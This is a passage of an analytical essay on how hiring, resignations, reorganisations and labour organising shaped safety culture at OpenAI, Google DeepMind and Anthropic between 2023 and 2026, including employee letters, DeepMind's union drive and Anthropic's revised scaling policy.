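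Part of the disagreement is about whom to count. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* divides the failures it wants to prevent into human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption. By that definition, someone who stops fraudsters from using ChatGPT is doing safety work. The 30 people Kokotajlo counted worked almost entirely on misaligned AI. OpenAI's total safety staff could well have grown through hiring for work on misuse while that group halved, and French-Owen's description of the company in 2025 suggests that it did. Neither French-Owen nor OpenAI said how many new safety staff the company hired.

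Researchers who could continue their projects elsewhere also lost less than the closures suggest. Kokotajlo acknowledged that some former Superalignment members had moved to teams where they could do similar work. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who resigned in May 2024, noted that many colleagues were still working on policy and ethics. But she warned that technology companies can weaken internal critics by dividing them.

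### Hiring, resignation and reorganisation

The table uses Kokotajlo's numbers to compare the effects of hiring and departures. It is based on the assumptions that all 30 AGI safety staff were at OpenAI in November 2023 and that the 16 who remained in August 2024 were still there in October, when Obsolete put the company's headcount at 1,700.

| | AGI safety staff | All staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
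| November 2023 | 30 | 770 | 3.9% |
| October 2024, had none of the 30 left | 30 | 1,700 | 1.8% |
| October 2024, with the departures | 16 | 1,700 | 0.9% |

Hiring alone would have cut the group's share by a little more than half, and departures then nearly halved what was left. The two had almost equal effects among the people working on AGI safety, while for OpenAI's early staff as a whole, hiring had a far larger effect than departures.

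Obsolete made a similar point about the whole company, observing that the staff of October 2024 were "mostly different" from those who had signed the letter for Altman. This was true, but hiring alone would have made it so. Even if all 770 signatories had stayed, they would have made up only 45% of the workforce.

There is some evidence that OpenAI's growth weakened its norms as well as reducing the share of staff who worked on safety. Campbell remembered colleagues commonly talking about AGI and safety, and such conversations become rarer when most new colleagues work on sales or apps. Kokotajlo thought that people's incentives and "what the majority thinks" shape which views count as reasonable inside a company. However, both are former safety staff describing a mood, and neither could separate the effect of new colleagues from that of leadership's new priorities. No one has pointed to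 a decision that went against safety staff because newcomers outvoted or outargued them.

The evidence for voluntary departure is much better, since many of those who left publicly explained why. Leike and Kokotajlo left because they had lost confidence in the company's priorities or leaders, while Brundage and Schulman gave mixed or friendly reasons. Kokotajlo said the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". A few exits were not voluntary. The Information reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) covers a later dispute over three more dismissals.

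The safety researchers resigned one at a time, and each departure left those who remained less able to bargain. If thirty of them had threatened to leave together unless they received their computing power, executives would have faced losing the whole field of safety research at OpenAI. Olson's theory of collective action fits this well, since every researcher could get a good job elsewhere by leaving, but only a successful group could change the budget.

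Reorganisation is also well documented, but OpenAI disbanded Superalignment after both its leaders had resigned, and broke up AGI Readiness as Brundage left. The closures therefore can't explain why those leaders went, though they help to explain Campbell's exit. The earlier decisions about computing power probably did more damage. Executives refused Superalignment the chips, its work stalled, Leike resigned and cited the shortage, and management then dissolved the leaderless team. Altman's victory in November 2023 had already removed Sutskever, the team's most powerful advocate.

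The loss of influence on AGI safety in 2024 resulted mainly from management's choices and the resignations that followed. Hiring may have made both easier, because a company with more products has more competing uses for its chips and can replace a group of researchers with less disruption. That link is plausible, but nobody has demonstrated it.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were still legal. Newsio's *Current and former OpenAI employees warn of AI’s serious risk* (2024) sets out what they wanted from AI companies:

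- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over these risks
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and others
- a culture of open criticism
- no retaliation against people who go public after internal channels have failed

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo et al., 2024) lists 11 signatories from OpenAI, seven of them former employees and four employed there at the time. All four current employees and two of the former ones signed anonymously. The other two signatories were Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, and Ramana Kumar, who had previously worked there.

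Four people were about 0.4% of OpenAI's staff at the time, whereas 97% had signed the letter for Altman six months earlier. The comparison is a little unfair, because there is no sign that the organisers tried to collect names across the company. Still, almost everything that had made signing low-risk in November was now missing. Executives did not support the signatories, no other company had offered to hire everyone, and a current employee who signed openly would have stood out.

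Former employees had also risked losing their vested equity. Until that spring, OpenAI made people who left sign an agreement that let it take back the equity if they criticised the company or revealed that the clause existed. Those who refused to sign lost it too. Daniel Ziegler, one of the letter's organisers, said in an interview carried by Podbean that he had not feared speaking out internally when he worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2021.

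OpenAI had partly met the signatories' first demand before they published it. After the news site Vox revealed the exit terms in May, Altman said that he was embarrassed, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, and that it would correct the paperwork, including for past employees who asked. Vox's reporting and its sources deserve more of the credit for this than the letter. The letter did help keep attention on the clauses in Washington, where Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan cited it when they questioned Altman about them (Warren and Trahan, 2024). The other demands required OpenAI to change how it handled dissent, and a letter from 11 of its current and former staff gave it little reason to do so.

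### The former employees' court brief

In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees asked the judge in Musk's lawsuit for permission to file a brief, although they were not parties to the case. No current employees took part. Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the request for them (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*).

OpenAI was then planning a restructuring that could have ended the nonprofit's control over the business. The 12 former employees argued that this would contradict the Charter and betray the trust of employees and donors who had joined or supported OpenAI because of its commitments, according to MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025). They treated the nonprofit structure as one of the terms on which they had taken their jobs, much as Baron and colleagues treat a founder's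 employment model.

Less than two weeks later, a larger group that included Lessig, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an open letter called *Not For Private Gain*. Fortune reports that they also sent it to the nonprofit's board. The letter's appeal to state attorneys general mattered more than its signatures, because those officials supervise charities and could have blocked the plan.

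In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It credited discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Former employees had argued publicly for this result, but so had other groups, and the attorneys general had legal power that the former employees lacked. Mowshowitz doubted how much they had won and titled a post "OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control" (listed by Bored Reading).

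OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025 with the foundation formally in charge, and presented it as giving the nonprofit "unprecedented resources". KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk's lawsuit failed in May 2026 and that he said he would appeal. The verdict was based on timing, so it did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises to the people who joined for its mission.

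## 2023–2026: Google DeepMind's merger, staff letters and union campaign

Google DeepMind's staff cannot threaten to leave their whole company without employees, as OpenAI's staff could, or appeal to the officials who supervise charities, as OpenAI's former employees could. Their lab is a division of Google, which had about 187,000 employees in mid-2025, according to Lee (2026). Google's executives decide who may buy the lab's models, and other parts of the company sell them.

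DeepMind's staff also have less money at stake in a crisis at their lab. In November 2023, many people at OpenAI would have lost a great deal of money if the company had collapsed. DeepMind's employees would lose much less because they hold stock in Alphabet, which earns most of its revenue from advertising. They therefore have less to fear from a fight with management, but they also lack one of the interests that united OpenAI's staff.

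### The merger and the move into products

Google combined DeepMind and Google Brain in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's success alarmed Google's management. Hassabis ran the new unit. Jeff Dean, Google's 30th employee and a co-founder of Brain, became chief scientist. DeepMind's managers had traditionally set research priorities, while Brain's researchers had more freedom to choose their own projects. In June 2024 Bloomberg reported that some researchers resented road maps that they felt others had imposed on them.

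Google moved the people who built models at Google Research, its other research arm, into DeepMind in April 2024, and the Gemini app team in October. Staff who transfer as a group bring their managers and habits with them, so they have less reason to adapt than someone who joins alone. Harrison and Carroll's simulations also suggest that a merged organisation blends more slowly while it is growing.

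Nolan (2026) interviewed three current employees and one former employee for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. An engineer who had been working 60-hour weeks had never seen Hassabis walk around the part of the office where people worked on Gemini. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office.

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. Google did not appoint a successor. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, now runs daily operations from California and reports to Pichai. Engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing its separate identity, and one called the change a "small step" in a longer trend. Google denied that power was moving to California and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and its autonomy in research.

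The reshuffle put Kavukcuoglu, an early employee who had joined DeepMind in 2012, in charge. Engineers in the London office said their office lost some authority. Dean's departure became public within minutes of the announcement.

### What researchers may publish

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had tightened its vetting of research papers. Generative AI papers that managers considered strategically important had to wait six months, and authors had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. One current researcher said they could not imagine the company now releasing its work on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as it had before. DeepMind said the new rules preserved its teams' ability to publish.

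Some researchers had complained to Hodson about layers of approval in 2019, so managers were tightening an existing practice. Competition with OpenAI explains the timing better than an influx of new colleagues does. Researchers who had joined to publish lost something they valued. They also lost some bargaining power, because a public record of good papers helps a scientist find another job.

Business Insider reported the same month that contracts kept some of DeepMind's British staff from joining a competitor for up to a year after they left.

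### The end of the weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025 Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, announced new AI principles. The 2018 version, which Google adopted after the Maven protest, listed weapons and some kinds of surveillance among the uses the company would not pursue. The new version has no such list. Google now promises human oversight and says it will go ahead where it judges that the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Hassabis and Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to protect national security.

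Employees could once show that a contract broke a rule by comparing it with the list. To object under the new principles, they have to dispute executives' judgement about costs and benefits, which is based on information that most staff never see.

Nolan reports that many engineers felt Google was going back on its ethical assurances. Turner, the safety researcher who later resigned over a Pentagon contract, recalls Hassabis telling staff that the principles had not changed. Nobody has published a survey of what the rest of the lab thought. But one of the founders announced the change, so newcomers did not force it on the founders.

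### First letter, first union members

DeepMind's staff had begun to organise before the pledge disappeared. In a letter dated 16 May 2024, nearly 200 of them asked the lab's leaders to investigate whether armed forces were using its technology, cut off any that were, and set up a body to prevent military use in future. *Time* revealed the letter that August. Employees told the magazine they had received no meaningful response.

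The signatories cited reports about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021 under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) says the contract forbids the companies from shutting off their services or denying them to particular government bodies. Google could not have met the demand in Israel's case without breaking the contract. Google says the work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) says it supplies Israel's military and top weapons manufacturers with advanced AI tools.

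*Time* put the 200 signatories at about 5% of DeepMind's staff, which implies a headcount of around 4,000. That share is very close to the 4.7% of Google's workforce who had signed the Maven letter. But it was Google that had signed the Nimbus contract, and the signatories were only about 0.1% of Google's workforce.

By then, employees who protested more disruptively clearly risked losing their jobs. In April 2024 Google had fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against Nimbus at its offices in New York and California.

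In April 2025, two months after the pledge ended, the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU). That was roughly 15% of DeepMind's 2,000 or so employees in Britain. At least five people had resigned over the Israeli contract and the new principles. Union members pay a monthly fee but don't have to tell their employer they have joined, which may be why more people were willing to join than to sign the letter.

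### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The next protests began with a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic did not allow the American military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department insisted that AI companies permit every lawful use, and it gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Officials threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry.

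Anthropic refused. The Pentagon applied the label and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline.

The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports. Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* quotes their demand that company leaders "put aside their differences and stand together" and keep refusing to permit the two uses. The organisers verified that each signatory worked for one of the companies but let signatories withhold their names from the public, and about half did.

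Lee counted 176 signatories from Google and 47 from OpenAI that Friday. *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) gives 573 and 93 for the next day. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 in total by 10 March, so about three-quarters had signed by the day after the deadline. The 28 February signatories made up about 0.3% of Google's staff and about 2% of OpenAI's. OpenAI's employees were nearly seven times as likely to sign, although six of every seven signatories worked at Google.

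The letter did not stop OpenAI from signing its agreement. Google staff had more success with a smaller target. The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reports that more than 100 Google AI employees wrote to Dean asking that Google adopt Anthropic's two limits. Turner, who organised that letter, puts the final number of signatories at about 250. Turner had reasoned that Google could replace a hundred ordinary engineers but would struggle to replace Dean.

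In March, Dean and other Google and OpenAI employees, acting in a personal capacity, signed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. The *New York Times* then reported that the brief, and memories of Maven, had made some Pentagon officials wary of relying on Google. Staff may therefore have delayed a contract without persuading their own management.

### Google's agreement and the letter to Pichai

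In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Under the agreement, the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, read the terms as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use the government wants.

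When news of the likely deal leaked, nearly 600 employees signed a letter to Pichai asking Google to "reject any classified workloads". They argued that the company could not otherwise be sure of avoiding serious harm. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that about 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed openly. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the total number of signatories later reached about a thousand. Google kept the contract and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military.

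Turner's essay in Transformer describes a more detailed proposal for contract terms and oversight, which experts in military and surveillance law praised. Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff. Junior colleagues gave it a first review, but the senior staff never replied, and Turner learned of the deal from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. Turner resigned in June. Turner also acknowledges that Google had stopped bidding for a separate drone contract after an ethics review, so internal objections could sometimes still succeed.

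| Date | Collective act | Participants | Participation rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Letter against military contracts | about 200 | 5% of DeepMind | No meaningful reply, according to staff |
| April 2025 | London staff seek to join the CWU | about 300 | 15% of DeepMind's British staff | Formal request for recognition a year later |
| February 2026 | Letter to Dean | 100 to 250 | Unknown | Dean backed Anthropic's lawsuit |
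| February 2026 | "We Will Not Be Divided" | 573 from Google, 93 from OpenAI | 0.3% of Google, 2% of OpenAI | Both companies signed with the Pentagon |
| April 2026 | Letter to Pichai | about 600, later about 1,000 | 0.3% to 0.5% of Google | Google kept the contract |

If Google employees had signed the letter to Pichai at the same rate as the 2018 Maven letter, it would have drawn about 8,800 names. It drew 1,000 at most, down from more than 4,000 for Maven. Growth can't explain this drop. Google's workforce had more than doubled since 2018, which would have cut the participation rate by more than half if the same number of people had signed, but it wouldn't have reduced the number of signatures. Oliver and Marwell would have expected a larger company to contain more people willing to act.

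Current and former employees gave Nolan several other explanations. Layoffs and cost-cutting had made people more cautious, and Google had closed many of the mailing lists that the Maven organisers used. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms, so Google could argue that refusing would put it at a disadvantage. Many staff did not know about the contract or the letter, because management had not told them about the negotiations. By Granovetter's reasoning, this lack of awareness matters a great deal, because people who would sign after seeing 500 names will not sign if they never see the letter.

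### The request for recognition

In May 2026 the union members formally asked Google to recognise the CWU and a second union, Unite, as representatives of DeepMind's London staff. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 98% of CWU members at DeepMind who voted had backed the request. Only members took part in the vote, and the union did not publish how many members it had there. Recognition would cover about 1,000 people.

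The members wanted Google to restore the 2018 pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. They also wanted to end Israeli and American military use of Google's AI. The CWU said the campaign could include "research strikes", in which employees would stop work on core products such as Gemini.

Google declined on 20 May but offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). By August the two sides were arguing over which staff the bargaining unit should include.

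In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer and union supporter who worked on electricity grids, resigned over the military contracts. She also published DeepMind's standard contract for researchers, which barred them from disparaging the company for life. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the company now plans to amend existing contracts. Liguori therefore won a concession that none of the letters had, although it was easy for Google to make and did not affect any military contract.

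Steinhorn's article, which is sympathetic to the union, also reports that a ballot of 1,200 employees was approaching at the start of December. The organisers stay anonymous, partly in imitation of a Serbian student movement without public leaders, and hope that more than half of the staff will vote. They think the London office has unusual bargaining power because its researchers are hard to replace. DeepMind has had no layoffs in years, so its staff may fear dismissal less than employees elsewhere at Google, where that fear weakened protest.

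### How British law counts the votes

If a British employer with more than 20 workers refuses to recognise a union, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can force the employer to do so. At least 10% of the bargaining unit must already be union members. The committee settles disputes over who belongs in the unit and usually orders a ballot unless most of the unit have joined the union.

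The Employment Rights Act 2025 made it easier for a union to win recognition from April 2026. Previously, the union had to show before a ballot that a majority would probably support it. It then needed a majority of the votes cast and the support of at least 40% of the whole unit. Parliament removed the first test and the 40% rule, so the union now wins if more people vote yes than no. Ministers can also lower the membership requirement to as little as 2%.

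The numbers in the table rise with the size of the unit. The first two sizes are the published estimates for London, the third is DeepMind's reported British headcount in 2025, and the last is roughly the number of people Google employs in Britain.

| Bargaining unit | Members needed to apply (10%) | Yes votes to win at 50% turnout | Yes votes to win at 80% turnout | Minimum under the old 40% rule |
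|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 251 | 401 | 400 |
| 1,200 | 120 | 301 | 481 | 480 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 501 | 801 | 800 |
| 7,000 | 700 | 1,751 | 2,801 | 2,800 |

A dispute over who belongs in the bargaining unit can matter more than the campaign that follows. Suppose the union has 300 firm supporters, about as many as were seeking to join in 2025. In a unit of 1,200, they would win if fewer than 300 colleagues voted against them, which is certain if turnout is below 50%. Under the old rule they would have needed 480 votes, so they would have lost at any turnout. In a unit of 7,000, they would be too few even to apply, and if a vote were held they would be sure of winning only if turnout was below 9%.

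Hiring can have the same effect as a wider bargaining unit. In 2023 the GMB union withdrew an application at Amazon's Coventry warehouse after learning that about 2,700 people worked there, nearly twice as many as it had thought. The union accused Amazon of recruiting extra staff to defeat it, which Amazon denied. The 2025 Act addresses this tactic by excluding people who join the unit after the union applies.

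Even if the union won recognition, DeepMind's staff would have limited rights over military work. When the committee imposes recognition, the employer must bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but it can refuse to bargain over other subjects. Steinhorn reports that Google is making this argument about DeepMind. The union could still offer concessions on pay in exchange for a right to refuse certain projects, or threaten a strike, but it could not require Google to negotiate about work for the Pentagon.

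Another recent change helps unions recruit. In November 2026, days after new rules on access to workplaces took effect, Google agreed to let the Prospect union meet staff at its British offices. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that these include the King's Cross site, where DeepMind is based. The agreement covers about 7,000 people, as Good News For The UK (2026) reports in *Google UK signs agreement allowing Prospect union to access workplaces*. Prospect is not one of the two unions that asked to represent DeepMind's staff, so it could become an ally or a competitor of those two.

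### American rules and a workforce in several countries

DeepMind's employees in California cannot vote in a London ballot. Under the National Labor Relations Act, American employees may act together over their working conditions whether or not they have a union. To get an election, a union must show that 30% of workers in a suitable bargaining unit want one, usually with signed cards. It then needs a majority of the votes cast to win.

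Supervisors, who lack this protection, cannot vote either. The law defines them by what they do, such as hiring, disciplining or directing other people, not by job title. The courts also exclude managers who help to set company policy. The 20 or so directors and vice presidents who signed the letter to Pichai made it more impressive, but most would probably fall into one of these groups if they worked in the United States, and so could not count towards a union election.

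Hiring can set back a slow union campaign. At a hypothetical lab with 3,000 American employees, 600 of them supervisors, organisers need signed cards from 30% of the other 2,400, or 720 people. If the lab hires another 1,000 engineers and salespeople while organisers are collecting cards, the requirement rises to 1,020, and 720 cards represent only 21% of the unit. Organisers could ask for a smaller unit, such as researchers alone, but the employer can argue that researchers have too much in common with the engineers around them to vote separately.

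Spreading staff over several countries has a different effect, which is to make collective bargaining harder. If 700 people at DeepMind opposed a contract, with 300 in London, 300 in California and 100 elsewhere, they could all sign the same petition. To bargain, they would have to organise separately under each country's law, and perhaps only the Londoners would be numerous enough in their own office to win a ballot.

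If Google hired another thousand people in California, the London union would need no more votes than before. But a strike in London would stop a smaller share of the work on Gemini, and managers would find it easier to move urgent projects to Mountain View. Some DeepMind engineers already describe steady pressure to move work there, which Google denies.

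## 2021–2026: Anthropic's attempt to keep its founding culture

Anthropic has no parent company to overrule its leaders, and all seven of its founders have stayed, so it should be better placed than any other lab to keep its early norms while growing fast. Its record is better than OpenAI's in some respects, but it has abandoned two safety policies it once presented as central. The founders were in charge both times, so newcomers did not force the changes on them.

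### Hiring for values

Anthropic has asked candidates to explain on its application form, in a few hundred words, why they want to work there, and has told them that it values the answer highly. Candidates later have an interview about their values and judgement. In Harrison and Carroll's model, such screening should raise the average commitment of recruits. But an interview can only test what people say, and candidates can easily read beforehand what Anthropic's leaders have written about AI risk.

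Anthropic also benefited from OpenAI's troubles. Jan Leike joined in May 2024 after resigning from OpenAI's Superalignment team, and John Schulman followed in August but left after about six months. Both had worked on AI safety for years. Hiring them reduced the early employees' share of the staff but probably strengthened the early employees' norms.

Dario Amodei told Lex Fridman in November 2024 that Anthropic had grown from about 300 to 800 people earlier that year and had then slowed down. He thought there was a turning point at around 1,000 employees, and said the company wanted to be much more careful about how it grew from there. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, and its headcount still rose more than fivefold over the next 21 months.

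### A third of the chief executive's time

In February 2026 Amodei, the chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic had 2,500 employees and that he spent "a third, maybe 40%" of his time looking after its culture. Every two weeks he talks to the company about its models and products, the industry and world politics, working from a three- or four-page document. He also writes often in a Slack channel that staff can read. He said he aims to describe problems honestly and avoid corporate language so that employees believe what he tells them.

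Altman spent about a third of his working week in 2023 recruiting for OpenAI, while Amodei spends a similar share mostly on people who have already joined Anthropic. Amodei's approach is socialisation by managers in Harrison and Carroll's sense, and new employees hear the same talk as everyone else.

Amodei's work on culture can only be so personal. Assuming a 60-hour week with 20 to 24 hours for culture, Amodei has about half a minute a week for each of 2,500 employees, or about 15 seconds for each of 5,300. Talks and written posts can reach any number of people, but somebody else has to notice whether a new account manager has taken them in.

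If the interview's figure of 2,500 was right for mid-February, Anthropic had been adding about 115 people a month since the end of 2024, and it then added about 370 a month until the end of September. The figure was a round number given in conversation, so the acceleration may have been smaller. Even so, most of Anthropic's employees in September had probably been hearing Amodei's talks for less than a year.

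### What staff can discuss

Anthropic's employees can see their leaders reason through difficult decisions. In July 2025 *Wired* published a long Slack message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states, and that this would probably enrich dictators. He called that a real downside but said it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should benefit from its success. A year earlier the company had ruled out Saudi money. Amodei explained the reversal to staff with unusual frankness, but only after he had made up his mind.

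As a company grows, its chief executive has more reason to be less frank with staff, because a message to thousands of people is likely to leak. In March 2026 another of Amodei's internal posts, which attacked OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, reached the press, and Amodei apologised for its tone.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged in 2024 that some of its employees had also signed agreements not to disparage the company when they left. McCandlish said that Anthropic had never tied these agreements to vested equity, as OpenAI had, and would not enforce them against anyone who raised a safety concern.

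### Equity and giving it away

The seven founders hold almost equal stakes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each has about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83 a share. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, or about $16 billion at that price, which would leave them with about $4 billion each.

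An equal split removes one common cause of quarrels between founders, and a large pledge makes it easier to believe that they are not motivated by money. But the pledge does little to reduce their power, because their control of the company does not depend on how many ordinary shares they keep. It may even make it safer for them to hold that power, since they personally lose less when a decision costs the company money.

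Employees can also give equity away, and Anthropic has offered early staff more generous donation matching than later staff. Its job advertisements once offered to match donations three to one, on up to half of an employee's equity grant. Later advertisements offered a one-to-one match on up to a quarter. For a grant of 200 shares, the most that charities could receive under the matching scheme fell from 400 shares (100 from the employee and 300 from Anthropic) to 100 (50 from each). The change was probably unavoidable once the shares became so valuable and the staff so numerous, but it left later employees who joined for the mission less able to support it through donations.

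When Meta offered AI researchers very large pay packages in the summer of 2025, Amodei also said Anthropic would not raise individual salaries to match, because it would be unfair to equally skilled colleagues. Benjamin Mann, who has been at the company since its first weeks, said most people who received these offers turned them down. Turning down such an offer is stronger evidence of commitment than an interview answer, although staff gave up less than it seemed because their own shares were rising quickly in value.

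### Who stayed and who arrived

The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. These figures come from online profiles, which have the weaknesses already described. They imply annual attrition of about 11% at Anthropic, 12% at DeepMind and 18% at OpenAI.

Good retention barely slowed the decline in earlier employees' share of staff. People who worked at Anthropic at the end of 2024 would have made up 13% of its staff in September 2026 with 15% attrition, and about 15% with 11% attrition.

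Anthropic's announcements give a rough idea of what the newcomers do. In September 2025 it planned to triple its workforce outside the United States and to expand its applied AI team, which helps business customers use Claude, fivefold within the year. It also recruited executives from established companies:

- Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, became its first chief product officer in 2024
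- Krishna Rao, who had worked in finance at Airbnb, became chief financial officer the same year
- Rahul Patil came from the payments company Stripe in 2025 to be chief technology officer

Patil succeeded McCandlish as chief technology officer, and McCandlish became chief architect and kept working on the training of large models. The founders hired outsiders to run product, finance and infrastructure but kept the top two jobs and much of the research and public policy work. This division should help Anthropic preserve its founding norms better than OpenAI, which lost three of its technical leaders in 2024.

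Less is known about how ordinary employees experienced the change. The most detailed account is Anthropic's own study, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, published in December 2025. Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Many now asked Claude questions they would once have asked a colleague. Some were glad not to bother anyone, while others missed the contact, and one senior engineer noticed that junior staff came by less often.

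The study was about productivity, and its participants all had technical jobs, but the finding also bears on culture. New employees learn what a company will and won't do partly by asking coworkers. If they ask Claude instead, veterans have fewer chances to pass that knowledge on. The founders' talks and documents then become more important, because they are among the few things every employee still shares.

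### The frontier norm

One early norm had weakened long before most of these people arrived. Anthropic wrote in its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude publicly only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

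In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and published test results in which it beat OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading model. Anthropic argued that it needed frontier models to do useful safety research and to influence policy and other labs. Even if that argument is right, the company no longer behaved as the essay had described. Anthropic had a few hundred employees at the time and the seven founders ran it, so dilution is a poor explanation for the change, and competition is a better one.

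### The promise to pause

The *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which Anthropic published in September 2023, was supposed to be firmer than a norm. It defined AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and listed safeguards for each level. If a model's abilities reached a level whose safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to pause until they were, whatever its competitors did.

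Safety researchers at Anthropic cited this promise when asked how they could work there. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the company, argued in an essay titled "RSPs are pauses done right" that a commitment to pause under stated conditions was more useful than a call for everyone to stop at once, because labs could adopt it immediately and governments could later turn it into law.

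The policy led Anthropic to apply the third level's safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because the company could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. Staff had to build better filters and tighten security. But Anthropic had already loosened some of the policy's terms, including how far its security had to guard against its own employees.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic issued a third version of the policy, which dropped the promise to hold back a model whenever the listed safeguards were missing. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic moved many of the strictest safeguards into the second group. In place of the old promise, the company committed to publishing safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Outside experts would review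 some of these reports.

*Time*, which broke the news, reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The old rule required a delay if safeguards were missing, but the new one lets a company in second place continue however dangerous its models are. In a close race, no one can be sure who is first. If every lab made the same promise, at most one of them would be bound by it at any moment.

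### Reasons for and against

Anthropic gave three reasons for the revision. Tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had regulated AI less than the company had hoped, and the political mood in Washington had turned against regulation. There were also some higher safeguards that no company could put in place alone. For example, protecting a model from the most capable foreign intelligence services would probably require a government's help.

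Jared Kaplan, a founder who was then responsible for the policy, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who worked on the revision, defended it on the forum LessWrong. He thought the old policy had been good at forcing the company to build safeguards that were within reach, but that when the required safeguards were out of reach, it tempted people to interpret test results so that the requirement did not apply. Karnofsky had spent years directing charitable money to AI safety before joining Anthropic in 2025, so he is not an example of a commercial hire diluting the mission. He is also married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president.

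Karnofsky's point about temptation is a good one. A rule with consequences too severe for a company to accept can damage honest testing, and an honest weak policy may be better than a strict one that staff learn to get around. The argument about competitors is a less convincing reason for changing course, because Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and the promise was valuable to outsiders because it did not depend on what competitors did. The change since 2023 was that Anthropic had far more revenue to lose by keeping the promise. Its revenue was around $100 million that year, and by February 2026 its sales were running at $14 billion a year.

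Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told *Time* that he understood the change but saw it as evidence that safety methods were not keeping up with capabilities. He warned that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

The staff who supported the revision did so under their own names. There is much less public record of opposition inside the company, so the balance of opinion among employees is unknown. Under the policy's rules, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy, both founders, proposed changes, and the board approved them without an employee vote after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

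The revision is therefore weak evidence that newcomers had more influence than the early staff. Growth could still have contributed indirectly, because a company with thousands of employees and many large customers has more to lose from a pause. But the founders had pursued that growth and decided what to give up for it.

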